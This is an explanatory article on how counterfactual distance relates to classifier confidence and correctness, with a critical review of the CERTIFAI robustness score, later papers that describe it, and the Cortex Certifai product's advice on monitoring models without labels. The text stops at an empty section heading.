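# Counterfactual distance as a measure of classifier confidence, and why a robustness score is not a measure of reliability

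## What the distance to a counterfactual measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A bank's loan model, for example, takes an application and returns "approve" or "refuse". In machine learning, a counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different answer. Banks and researchers can use counterfactuals to explain decisions to the people affected. The size of the change needed to get a different answer is also a rough gauge of how hard a model is to fool. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) averages that size over many inputs and reports the result as a robustness score for the whole model.

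A large distance to the counterfactual is sometimes, but not always, a sign that the model is right. We need a few definitions and a little algebra to see when.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the usual illustration. A bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, but would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. The imagined application with the higher income is the counterfactual. Somewhere between the two applications is the classifier's decision boundary, the set of all points where its answer changes. The statement about £45,000 describes only the bank's model. Wachter and colleagues point out that one can make such a statement without knowing any causal relationship in the world, and a pay rise might not improve the applicant's chance of repaying.

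### The boundary distance depends on the metric

The boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters its predicted class. "Smallest" needs a metric, a rule for adding up changes in features that come in different units. Suppose the bank looks at income and at years in the current job. Is £6,000 a bigger change than one year? *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) answers by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between an applicant's value and the median one, and then adding up the results:

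d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

Say the typical gap is £6,000 for income and one year for time in the job. In those units the applicant on £30,000, with one year in the job, sits at (5, 1). Let the bank's model be

score = 0.8 × income + 0.6 × years − 6.6

with approval above zero. The applicant scores 4 + 0.6 − 6.6 = −2, a refusal.

Under the metric just given (a weighted Manhattan distance), the shortest way to raise the score to zero is to change only income, because income has the larger weight. That takes 2.5 units, or £15,000, and gives the £45,000 of the original example. Under Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line metric, the advice is to change both features, because the nearest point on the boundary has an income of £39,600 and 2.2 years in the job, at a distance of 2. (Strictly, approval takes slightly more than this, since a score of exactly zero is a tie.) Hamming distance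 counts only how many features differ, so raising income alone and staying in the job about three years and four months longer are both at a distance of 1. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) works with Hamming distance, and because of ties like this it builds its explanation from all the closest points with a different prediction instead of picking one.

So one applicant and one model have given distances of 2.5, 2 and 1. A distance means little until someone states the metric.

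The boundary distance is easy to calculate by hand for the linear model above, but not for most classifiers. For those, software searches for a counterfactual and reports the distance to whichever one it finds, called the counterfactual distance. Under the same metric, this can overestimate the boundary distance but never underestimate it.

### Which quantities need true labels

Anyone with access to the model can compute a counterfactual distance without knowing whether any of the model's predictions are correct. The same is true of confidence, which is usually measured as the probability the model assigns to its predicted class.

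Checking whether a prediction is correct, by contrast, requires comparing the predicted class with the true label. For a loan, the label is whether the applicant repays. The bank learns this about the people it lends to, perhaps years later, but may never learn it about the people it refuses.

Measuring reliability also requires labels, and they have to come from cases like those the classifier will face in use. NIST, the US standards institute, adopts an international standard that defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST describes reliability as a goal for the overall correctness of an AI system in its expected use. A high score on last year's applications is evidence about performance on this year's only to the extent that the two sets are similar.

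Calibration connects confidence to correctness. A model is calibrated if, of all the predictions it makes with confidence c, a share c turn out correct, whatever c is. Ten predictions at 0.7 should contain seven right ones. The standard measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N predictions by confidence into M bins of equal width (usually 15, according to *Beyond ECE* (2026)) and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

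ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine pictures and five bins. The top bin holds three predictions, with confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83. Their average is 0.87, but only two are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. That gap is weighted by a third because the bin holds three of the nine predictions. The bin below holds four predictions with an average confidence of 0.69, and three are correct, so accuracy is 0.06 higher than confidence. The last two predictions average 0.55, and one is correct. The weighted sum of the gaps, which can't be calculated without the true labels, is about 0.104.

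Pavlovic also gives an example of how little calibration guarantees. Seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero, even though it is wrong on every dog and toad. Because this classifier always gives the same answer, it has no decision boundary and no counterfactual exists, so it would count as infinitely robust by distance alone.

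A distance can also indicate whether a prediction is correct if its sign depends on the true class. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) describes a score that measures how far a model's output lies from the border between a correct and an incorrect prediction. The score is negative when the top class is the true one and positive when it is not, so the sign can't be determined without knowing the true class. Because the score is a distance between outputs (probabilities or raw scores), it does not measure how much the input would have to change.

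### Distance and confidence in a linear model

The bank's model is linear, which means it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The score is w·x + b, with weights w = (0.8, 0.6) and constant b = −6.6. The boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0. This is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more.

Now take a step of length t away from x. If the step runs perpendicular to the boundary, the score changes by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector (here √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1). A step of the same length in any slanting direction changes the score by less. So the shortest step that brings the score to zero has length

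r = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which describes an early method for finding small changes that fool image classifiers, gives the step as −(w·x + b)w/‖w‖², which has length r. For the applicant, r = 2/1 = 2, the Euclidean distance found earlier.

A common way to turn a linear score into a probability is logistic regression, which passes the score through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The model's confidence in whichever class it predicts is then σ(|w·x + b|). Since |w·x + b| equals ‖w‖r,

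confidence = σ(‖w‖r)

The model's confidence is 0.5 on the boundary and rises towards 1 as the distance r grows. Within one linear model, sorting inputs by distance therefore gives the same order as sorting them by confidence, so people who read distance as confidence are right to that extent.

Multiplying w and b by 3 leaves the boundary where it was, because 3(w·x + b) is zero exactly where w·x + b is zero. Every applicant gets the same decision. The refused applicant now scores −6, but ‖w‖ is now 3, so r is still 2. The confidence, however, rises from σ(2) = 0.88 to σ(6) = 0.998. If we read these confidences as probabilities of being correct, the chance of error has fallen from one in eight to one in four hundred, even though no decision or distance has changed.

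The distance determines the confidence only if ‖w‖ is also known, and ‖w‖ varies from model to model. If the average applicant is 2 units from the boundary in one bank's model and 3 units in another's, the second model is not necessarily more confident.

Deep networks usually end in a linear layer, and much the same algebra applies to that last step. Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, works it out for the embedding, the vector of internal features that a network computes before its final classification layer. If the nearest boundary in the embedding is at least δ away, the confidence is at least

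e^(ρδ) / (e^(ρδ) + n − 1)

where n is the number of classes and ρ is the smallest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. With n = 2 this is σ(ρδ), the logistic formula again. In his example, an image classifier with ten classes, ρ is 0.876, and an input at least 5.07 from every boundary is sure to get a confidence of 90% or more. There is a ceiling too: an input within 0.42 of a boundary cannot get more than 60%.

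These distances are between embeddings, so the bound does not apply to the pixel distance between a photograph and its counterfactual. How far an embedding moves when someone edits the pixels depends on all the earlier layers. The formula also depends on the weights, as it did in the bank's model, so a network with a different ρ would need a different distance for the same 90%.

### When distance also tracks correctness

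The algebra so far does not use the true labels, so connecting distance with correctness requires an assumption about where those labels come from.

Take a single feature x and two equally common classes, applicants who will repay and applicants who will default. Among those who will default, x follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with its centre at −1; among those who will repay, the centre is at +1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The model puts its boundary at 0, where the curves cross, and approves everyone above it. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an applicant at x will repay as the height of the right-hand curve divided by the sum of both heights:

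P(repays | x) = e^(−(x−1)²/2) / (e^(−(x−1)²/2) + e^(−(x+1)²/2)) = σ(2x)

The approval has a 0.73 chance of being right at x = 0.5 and a 0.98 chance at x = 2. The distance to the boundary is |x|, so distance tracks correctness very well here. This is because the two classes are equally likely at the boundary, and the odds shift steadily towards one class as the distance from it grows.

In some real data, misclassified points do tend to lie closer to the boundary. *Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026) applies a support vector classifier, which draws a flat boundary through a transformed feature space, to a set of metal alloys. The median absolute score is 0.745 for the alloys the model gets wrong and 1.233 for those it gets right. In a permutation test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is 0.0002. The paper treats these scores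 as distances. They are actually distances multiplied by ‖w‖, but this doesn't change their ranking within a single model. The medians describe only typical cases, so some errors could still lie far from the boundary.

For these bell curves, the true chance of being right is σ(2x), so among logistic models with a boundary at 0, the calibrated one has ‖w‖ = 2. At x = 2, a model with ‖w‖ = 1 reports a confidence of 0.88, which is too low, and one with ‖w‖ = 3 reports 0.998, which is too high. All three models have the same boundary, so the distance to it is 2 in each case. Identifying the calibrated model requires labelled data, as does any method of converting a distance into a probability of being correct.

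Now suppose that repayment also depends on things the application form doesn't record, such as illness or job loss, and that these reverse the outcome for a random 20% of applicants. The best boundary is still at 0, so every distance is unchanged. But at x = 2 the chance that an approval is right drops to 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.79, and at x = 0.5 it drops to 0.64. A greater distance still means a higher chance of being right, though it never exceeds 80%. At a distance of 2, about one approval in five is now wrong, compared with one in fifty before.

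Random errors in the training labels are a different problem, because they can change the model itself. Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, changed the labels on randomly chosen training examples, retrained several classifiers, and applied them to clean validation data. The decision tree made much the same predictions however many labels they changed. The neural network became erratic and stopped predicting one of the three classes. Whether bad labels move the boundary seems to depend heavily on the kind of classifier.

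A misplaced boundary makes distance a worse guide to reliability than noise in the outcomes does. If the boundary in the clean bell-curve example is at +2 instead of 0, the model refuses everyone between 0 and 2, although most of them would repay. An applicant at x = 0.5 is 1.5 from the boundary, farther than many safe decisions in the original model, but the refusal is right only 27% of the time. An applicant at x = 2.1 is only 0.1 from the boundary, but the approval is right 98.5% of the time, so ranking the two decisions by distance would put the less reliable one first.

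For refusals, greater distance eventually goes with greater accuracy again. A refusal at a distance of 2 is right about half the time, and one at a distance of 4 is right 98% of the time. In the original model, refusals reached that accuracy at a distance of 2. Without labels, one cannot tell which model one is looking at, because distances are measured to the model's own boundary, wherever that is.

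### Near or far, right or wrong

A prediction can be right or wrong whether its input is near the boundary or far from it, and the bank's two-feature model has an example of each of the four combinations. *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (Karr, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports actual counts from a study of DNA sequences. The researchers took 5,869 simulated fragments, each 101 letters long, from three virus genomes, and used a classifier to identify which virus each fragment came from, using Bayes' rule with equal starting odds. They then tried all 404 ways of changing one letter in each fragment. In the table, a fragment counts as near the boundary if at least one of those changes altered the classifier's answer.

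| | Loan example | DNA fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Far and right | £60,000 and four years in the job, approved at a distance of 3.8, repays | 3,696 |
| Far and wrong | The same application, but the employer folds and the borrower defaults | 382 |
| Near and right | £45,600 and one year in the job, approved at a distance of 0.08, repays | 1,092 |
| Near and wrong | The same application, defaults | 699 |

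Distance was informative in this study, since the classifier was right on 91% of the far fragments and 61% of the near ones. A fragment counts as far if no single-letter change alters the classifier's answer, though a two-letter change might. But 382 of the 1,081 errors, more than a third, were on far fragments. A reviewer who rechecked only the near fragments would have missed all of these errors and spent much of their time on near fragments, most of which the classifier had got right.

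Karr and colleagues warn against mistaking certainty for correctness, because in some regions a classifier may give every input the same label, right or not. Karr and Ruane produced such a case with the same kind of fragments. They swapped letters at random in the training data, retrained four classifiers, and tested them on uncorrupted fragments. Accuracy fell gradually until the chance of a swap reached about 75% per letter, then collapsed. From that point the classifiers labelled almost every fragment adenovirus, whatever its source. For three of the four, the boundary then began to disappear, so more and more fragments counted as far from it. The decision tree was the exception, with at least 70% of the fragments on its boundary throughout. The test set held 2,000 fragments from each of three viruses, so a classifier that labels every fragment adenovirus gets 4,000 of the 6,000 wrong,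 even though no change to any fragment will alter its label.

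## CERTIFAI: average counterfactual distance as a robustness score for a model

CERTIFAI averages counterfactual distances over many inputs to give a robustness score for a model. Sharma and two colleagues described it in a 2019 preprint and a shorter 2020 conference version. Two of the three worked at CognitiveScale, the company behind the commercial tool Cortex Certifai. The method uses only a model's predictions, so it works even when the owner keeps the model's internals secret.

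### The search for a counterfactual

CERTIFAI looks for counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. For the loan applicant from the last section, who has an income of 5 units and one year in the job, the search generates random applications and keeps the ones the model would approve. Two of these might be (8, 3) and (9, 1), which are 5 and 4 away from the applicant under the Manhattan metric. An application's fitness is 1 divided by its distance, so the second is fitter.

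The algorithm then makes new candidates from the fittest ones. Crossover swaps feature values between two candidates. Combining the income of the first with the job tenure of the second gives (8, 1), which the model approves at a distance of only 3. Mutation changes a value at random. Lowering the income in (8, 1) to 7.6 gives an approved application at a distance of 2.6. Lowering it to 7 gives a refused application, which the algorithm discards. After a set number of generations, the fittest survivor is the counterfactual. The true boundary distance here is 2.5, so a search that stopped at 2.6 would have come close.

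The conference version acknowledges that the search may miss the nearest counterfactual, as may any practical method for arbitrary models. Schleich and colleagues (2021), in *GeCo*, compared CERTIFAI with their own search. CERTIFAI's code was not public, so they reimplemented it. They found the paper unclear about how to choose the starting population, and used real records that already had the desired outcome. On 5,000 cases from two datasets, with a decision tree as the model, their own search found closer counterfactuals on average. On the credit card data, it changed 1.27 features per case, compared with 3.15 for their version of CERTIFAI. The original might do better or worse, depending on its starting population.

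A search that stops too early makes the model look more robust than it is. If the search does worse on one model than on another, some of the difference between their scores comes from the search.

Users can also restrict the search, which changes the distances. For one person whom the paper's diabetes model judged to be at high risk, the unrestricted search lowered the body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which Sharma and colleagues call infeasible. When limits were set on what could change, the search instead lowered the person's glucose from 115 to 71, a bigger change in the units of the metric. Limits can never bring the nearest counterfactual closer, so two people who set different limits can get different robustness scores for the same model.

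### Distances for tables and images

For numerical features in a table, CERTIFAI uses the MAD-weighted metric from the loan example. Categorical features, such as occupation, get a simple matching distance, which depends on how many of them differ. The preprint weights the two parts by the share of features of each kind:

d(x, c) = (n_con / n) · NormAbs(x, c) + (n_cat / n) · SimpMat(x, c)

Here n_con and n_cat are the numbers of numerical and categorical features, n is their total, NormAbs is the numerical part and SimpMat is the categorical part. The conference version adds the two parts without weights. For a form with eight numerical features and two categorical ones, the preprint's formula gives the numerical part four times the weight of the categorical part, so the two versions may choose different counterfactuals for the same person. Both versions can print the same table of robustness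 scores because the datasets in it contain only numerical measurements, for which the two formulas agree.

For images, the distance is 1/SSIM. SSIM, the structural similarity index, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for images that look more alike to people. Two identical images have an SSIM of 1, so their distance is 1, whereas an ordinary metric would give 0. An image score of 1.06 is therefore only 0.06 above the lowest possible value.

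### From distances to a score

The Counterfactual Explanation-based Robustness Score, or CERScore, is the expected distance between an input x and the counterfactual c* that the search finds for it:

CERScore = E[d(x, c*)]

In practice, one estimates the score by averaging the counterfactual distance over a sample of inputs. The formula doesn't include the true label, so a wrong prediction far from the boundary raises the score exactly as much as a right one at the same distance.

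The normalised version, NCERScore, is meant for comparing models trained on different datasets. It divides the CERScore by the typical distance between two data points of the same class:

NCERScore = E[d(x, c*)] / Σₖ P(class k) · E[d(xᵢ, xⱼ) | xᵢ and xⱼ in class k]

Suppose the average counterfactual distance for the bank's model is 2, and that the 60% of applicants who repay are on average 4 units apart, while the 40% who default are on average 5 units apart. The denominator is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4, and the normalised score is 2/4.4 = 0.45. If the classes are the true labels, every model tested on this dataset has the same denominator, so normalising doesn't change how the models rank. The labels only set the scale of the score, because the formula doesn't compare any prediction with its label.

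Sharma and colleagues also use the average distance to measure unfairness. They calculate it separately for each group of people and call it the group's burden. In a census dataset, among people with the unfavourable outcome (a low income), the burden was greater for Black people and for those listed under "Other" than for the remaining racial groups. People in these two groups would need larger changes to get a better prediction, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a possible sign of unfairness. They therefore count a large distance in the model's favour when they measure robustness, but against it when they measure unfairness.

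### What an average hides

Suppose every input is at a distance of 1.0 from the boundary of model A. For model B, half the inputs are at 0.1 and half at 2.1. B scores 1.1 and A scores 1.0, so B is more robust by this measure. But a change of size 0.2 can alter B's answer on half of its inputs and can't alter any of A's, while a change of size 1.5 can alter all of A's answers but only half of B's. Which model is harder to fool therefore depends on the size of the change.

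This is easier to see if we write the average as an area. Let S(t) be the share of inputs that are more than t away from the boundary. Then

average distance = ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt

For A, the curve stays at 1 until t = 1 and then drops to 0, so the area is 1. For B, it stays at 1 until t = 0.1, then at one half until t = 2.1, so the area is 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1. B's area is larger because its curve gains more over A's after t = 1 than it loses before. Robustness to small errors in the data depends on S(t) for small t, which the average doesn't reveal.

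Using the median instead would not solve the problem. If a few of B's inputs moved from the near group to the far one, its median would jump to 2.1, although almost half the inputs would still be at 0.1.

### Three image networks

Sharma and colleagues computed the score for three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 50 random images from each of 100 random classes, 5,000 in all. For each image, they searched for a counterfactual that the network would put in the class it had rated second most likely for the original. This condition can lengthen the distance, because the nearest boundary may belong to another class. For comparison, they computed CLEVER, an earlier robustness score that requires the network's gradients.

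| Network | CERScore | 95% confidence interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

Both scores rank the networks in the same order, which Sharma and colleagues take as evidence that their method works without access to a model's internals. The agreement is some evidence of this, but two unrelated rankings of three networks would match one time in six. The order of the bottom two networks is also uncertain because their intervals overlap between 1.06 and 1.08. An image-by-image comparison might resolve this, but the paper reports only averages.

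The paper also interprets Inception-v3's score as an average SSIM of 1/1.17 = 0.85, and concludes that attacks on this network would be easier to spot. The arithmetic is slightly off, because each distance is 1/SSIM, and the reciprocal of the average distance can be lower than the average SSIM. For example, two images with SSIMs of 1 and 0.5 have an average SSIM of 0.75, but their distances of 1 and 2 average 1.5, which converts back to 0.67. The true average SSIM for Inception-v3 is therefore at least 0.85 and could be a good deal higher.

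Inception-v3's interval is also strangely wide. If this is an ordinary confidence interval for the mean of 5,000 independent distances, the standard deviation must be about 2.9. No distance can be below 1, so a mean of 1.17 with that much spread would require a few enormous distances. For example, 17 images at a distance of 50 and the other 4,983 at almost exactly 1 would give both the mean and the interval in the table. Inception-v3 would then rank first only because of those 17 images, and would rank last without them. Other patterns would also fit, and the interval may have a different basis. Sharma and colleagues say they assumed normally distributed distances, which can't be exactly right for a quantity with a minimum of 1. A histogram would have shown whether a few large distances raised the mean.

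The paper gives no accuracy for these three networks, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a higher score goes with more correct predictions. In a smaller experiment in the preprint, Sharma and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it got 99.46% of the test images right. They found counterfactuals that look almost identical to the originals, so this network had high accuracy but short counterfactual distances. They conclude that such "highly-accurate networks" are easy to fool.

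### Three tabular datasets

The second comparison covers a decision tree, a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. The datasets are 768 records from a diabetes study of Pima women, 569 breast tumours and 150 iris flowers. Each cell gives the normalised score, then the accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | Decision tree | SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
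| Pima diabetes | 0.074; 73.25% | 0.387; 81.42% | 0.486; 98.61% |
| Breast cancer | 0.081; 95.80% | 0.121; 96.50% | 0.124; 96.50% |
| Iris | 0.132; 95.67% | 0.235; 95.67% | 0.241; 95.67% |

On Pima, score and accuracy rise together. The tree's counterfactuals are on average 7% as far away as another person of the same class, while the neural network's are almost half as far. A reader who saw only this row might conclude that the score predicts accuracy.

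The Iris row is the clearest evidence against that. All three models have the same accuracy, but the neural network's score is 1.8 times the tree's, so the score is not measuring accuracy here. The breast cancer row is similar. Its accuracies are consistent with a test set of 143 tumours, a quarter of the data, on which the tree made six errors and the other two models made five each. The tree's score is about a third lower than theirs, despite the difference of only one error.

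The Pima row also depends on an accuracy that is hard to believe. The neural network's 98.61% is 17 points above the SVM's on the same dataset. Elsewhere in the preprint, another neural network reaches 99.6% on this dataset after training on 80% of the records and testing on the other 20%, about 154 people. One error would give 99.4% and no errors would give 100%, so 99.6% can't be the result of a single test. It could be an average over several splits. Three errors among all 768 people would also give 99.6%, but then most of the test records would also have been training records. The preprint doesn't give enough detail to tell. Until someone reproduces the 98.61%, the Pima row is weak evidence that distance and accuracy go together.

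(The Iris accuracy has a similar oddity, since no test set drawn from 150 flowers can give exactly 95.67%. Thirteen errors over ten test sets of 30 flowers would. This matters less, because the comparison only needs the three accuracies to be equal.)

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the neural network is the most robust model on all three datasets. Its lead over the SVM is 0.003 on breast cancer and 0.006 on Iris, and the table has no confidence intervals. Since the search is random and may miss the nearest counterfactual, a second run could easily reverse gaps this small. The gap between the tree and the other two models is much larger.

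### Harder to fool, or a better fit?

Sharma and colleagues claim only that if one model's counterfactuals are farther away on average than another's, the first model is harder to fool. This is close to a definition, and there is little to object to apart from the problems with averages and with the search. They do not claim that the model with the higher score makes fewer mistakes.

To explain the Pima result, they also say that the tree's low accuracy suggests such a simple model cannot capture how the classes separate, and that more points therefore lie near its boundary. But a poor fit does not always produce short distances, and distance is not a reliable sign of how well a model fits. In the bell-curve example of the last section, moving the boundary to the wrong place made the model less accurate and left many inputs farther from the boundary.

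The explanation also fails on Iris, where the tree fits as well as the other models but still has the lowest score. The preprint plots two of the four flower measurements with each model's boundary and notes that the points lie closer to the tree's boundary on average, but this describes the low score without explaining it. A likelier reason is that many boundaries can separate the same flowers equally well, and the usual way of training a tree does not favor boundaries that leave more space around them. The conference version omits the plot and reports only that the tree has the lowest score despite similar accuracy.

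The preprint ends the comparison by advising that a developer "can choose the most robust model based on the NCERScore", which the conference version also drops. This is reasonable advice for someone who has already decided that they want the model that is hardest to fool. The score would not help a developer choose the most accurate model on Iris, where the models do not differ in accuracy. On Pima it would pick the most accurate model, but the developer could also find that model by comparing the accuracies in the table.

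### How later papers describe the score

Some later descriptions stay close to the original. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) states only that robustness increases when the best counterfactuals are farther from the input.

Other papers change the score's meaning. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) first describes CERScore correctly as a measure of a model's robustness, but then introduces its formula as giving the robustness of the generated counterfactuals. That is a different property, because a counterfactual is robust if it still gets the new answer after small further changes, and a model can have distant counterfactuals that aren't robust.

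The most important change is in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (Doyle-Finch and Freitas, 2025), which describes CERTIFAI as a response to several problems, including robustness. It defines robustness as a model's ability "to generalise well and maintain accuracy when presented with new data". CERScore does not measure this, because one can compute it without knowing whether the model was accurate. The paper's next description is closer to what CERScore measures: a robust model is not oversensitive to small changes, so it misclassifies fewer points that differ only slightly from ones it classified correctly. This is true, but it covers only new data that closely resemble data the model already classifies correctly. If the original prediction was wrong, the same insensitivity makes the model keep that wrong prediction for similar points.

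*ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and colleagues, 2022) presents a successor to CERTIFAI that also scores a model by its average counterfactual distance. It uses a different metric and a faster search, which starts from a real training record of another class. The paper describes the score as a measure of how hard the model is to deceive, but also of how well it has learned to tell the classes apart.

Their own results don't support the second description. On Iris, their SVM has a robustness score of 84.41 and a performance score of 96.67, while XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, has lower robustness (68.65) and better performance (98.33). The disagreement is larger on a dataset about wine quality:

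| Model (wine quality) | Robustness | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 83.54 | 73.38 |
| Logistic regression | 79.07 | 70.18 |
| XGBoost | 70.05 | 91.95 |
| SVM | 52.13 | 88.00 |

The two models with the highest robustness have the lowest performance on a measure such as accuracy or F1 (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms). If robustness showed how well a model had learned to tell good wine from bad, the neural network should not perform so much worse than XGBoost.

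ComplAI then combines the scores into an "AI Trust Factor", which in this experiment is the unweighted average of robustness, performance and a score for how simple the model's counterfactual explanations are. An extra point of robustness can therefore offset a lost point of performance. On the wine data, the neural network has the highest Trust Factor, 77.24 compared with 76.64 for XGBoost, even though its performance score is almost 19 points lower than XGBoost's.

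## Cortex Certifai: using the score to monitor a model without labels

CognitiveScale built the CERTIFAI method into a commercial product, Cortex Certifai, and launched it in 2019. AIwire (2019) reported that the product would give each model a "FICO-like" score, named after the credit score American lenders use. The demonstration paper *Certifai* (Henderson, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a toolkit for comparing models before deployment and monitoring a model afterwards. Unlike the original method, the product accepted only tabular data. CognitiveScale archived the product's public code in April 2024 and no longer maintains it, but the documentation is still useful for its unusually specific advice on how to use a robustness score.

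### The AI Trust Index

Certifai scored a model by taking its average counterfactual distance, normalised much as in the NCERScore, and converting it to a scale from 0 to 100. CognitiveScale's *Certifai Algorithm Primer* describes the conversion only as "proprietary", non-linear and monotonic. Because it is monotonic, a longer average distance never gets a lower score. But because it is also non-linear and secret, a customer can't tell whether the step from 40 to 50 represents as much extra distance as the step from 80 to 90.

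The score also depends on whether we average the distances before or after converting them. In the last section, every input to model A was at a distance of 1.0, while half of model B's were at 0.1 and half at 2.1. If the function is 100d/(1 + d), averaging first gives A a score of 50 and B a score of 52. Converting each distance first gives A 50 and B 38. CognitiveScale's *Robustness*, another page of the documentation, lists averaging before normalising, which would keep the ranking by average distance.

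The robustness score then went into the AI Trust Index, or ATX. According to CognitiveScale's *AI Trust Index*, this is a weighted average of four scores, with equal weights unless the user changes them:

ATX = (robustness + fairness + explainability + performance) / 4

Explainability is higher when the counterfactuals change fewer features. Fairness is 100 when every group has the same average burden. Performance is a measure such as accuracy and is the only one of the four that compares predictions with true labels.

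Here are two invented models that differ only in accuracy and robustness.

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness | Explainability | ATX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 72.5 |
| Model B | 65 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 73.75 |

Model B makes 35 mistakes in every 100 decisions and model A makes 10, yet B has the higher index because its 30 extra points of robustness count for more than its 25 fewer points of accuracy. ComplAI's Trust Factor has the same weakness. A user could fix this case by giving accuracy more than 1.2 times the weight of each of the other scores, but would have to notice the problem first.

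The number of mistakes that a given distance can offset also depends on the secret function that converts distances into robustness scores. A different monotonic function might have given robustness scores of 50 and 60 instead of 40 and 70. The models would rank the same on robustness, but A would have the higher index, 75 against 71.25.

In CognitiveScale's documentation, *Interpret Scan Results* compares four loan-approval models and shows that the choice of weights changes which one ranks first. The support vector classifier performs best but has the lowest fairness score. The neural network ranks first on an equally weighted ATX, but logistic regression does when the user gives performance more weight and explainability less. The neural network's lead may not be due to robustness, since it is also fairer and easier to explain than the support vector classifier.

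The documentation also suggests uses for the robustness score on its own. Business decision-makers might recommend the highest-scoring model for production, and compliance officers might approve models that reach a certain threshold. But a robustness threshold of 80 doesn't limit how many errors a model makes, whereas a model that reaches an accuracy threshold of 90% was wrong on at most one test case in ten. Without the conversion function, the compliance officer also can't tell what distance a score of 80 represents.

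### The two-moons example

CognitiveScale's *Interpret Scan Results for Data Scientists* makes a more careful case for the score, using a simulated dataset with two features. The dataset, known as "two moons", has two classes whose points form interlocking crescents. A small neural network learns to separate the classes, and a setting called alpha controls how closely it fits the training points. The boundary winds around individual points when alpha is small and becomes smoother as alpha increases.

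A boundary that winds around individual points is a sign of overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training data that don't recur in new data. Such a boundary also passes close to many points, so their counterfactuals are near and the robustness score is low. In the example, the score is below 0.15 for every alpha up to 0.1, and training accuracy is high but test accuracy is low. At alpha = 1, which CognitiveScale chooses, the score is 21.09 and the network does well on both sets.

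At alpha = 10, the network is too simple to follow the crescents and does poorly on both sets. This is the most informative setting because the fit is bad for the opposite reason. If the robustness score were higher at 10 than at 1, a manager who picked the highest-scoring model would pick a bad one, but if it were lower, the manager could have used the score to find the best setting without any labels. The text gives no robustness score for alpha = 10 and no figures for the accuracies it describes. Both should be in the notebook that produced the figures. CognitiveScale's *Get started in Jupyter Notebooks* links to a public repository of such notebooks, now archived, but a search did not find this one.

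The missing score is hard to guess. A smoother boundary usually lies farther from the points, but a nearly straight one would cut through both crescents and pass close to many points.

The documentation also treats low robustness as a sign of overfitting in a medical example, with four models of diabetes trained on the Pima data. The decision tree and the neural network score much lower than the other two. In one of the tree's counterfactuals, lowering a woman's glucose level from 155 to 154, with nothing else changed, switches the prediction from no diabetes to diabetes. A doctor would expect the opposite, if anything. CognitiveScale sensibly advises checking whether the models really are overfitted by comparing their accuracy on the training and test data, which requires labels.

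(On the same dataset, Sharma and colleagues had found the neural network to be the most robust of their three models. The difference may come from how each network was trained, and CognitiveScale says it had not optimised the models in its example.)

### Choose by accuracy, then watch the score

In the two-moons example, CognitiveScale recommends measuring robustness alongside accuracy, not in place of it, while tuning the model. It advises choosing the settings that do best on the measures that use true labels, and recording the chosen model's robustness score. Once the model is in use, CognitiveScale advises checking that the score doesn't drift too far below or above that value. It doesn't set a fixed threshold because, it says, what is acceptable depends on the use.

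Monitoring without labels is needed because labels can take a long time to arrive. Solozobov (2026), an independent researcher, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. A bank that waits for its loans to mature could use a failing model for years before finding out. Solozobov's paper, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tests several ways to monitor a model in the meantime.

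The advice also avoids the worst mistakes described in the last section. It compares a model only with its own past, so differences between types of model and the shape of the secret function don't matter. If the model hasn't changed and the score moves by more than randomness in the search and the sample can explain, the inputs must have changed. That is a good reason to look at them, and perhaps to pay for some labels. According to Red Hat Marketplace's *Cortex Certifai*, the product also scored data drift separately, so customers did not have to rely on robustness alone to detect changes in the inputs.

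The trouble starts when the score stays put and someone concludes that the model is still accurate.

### Accuracy can fall while the score stays the same

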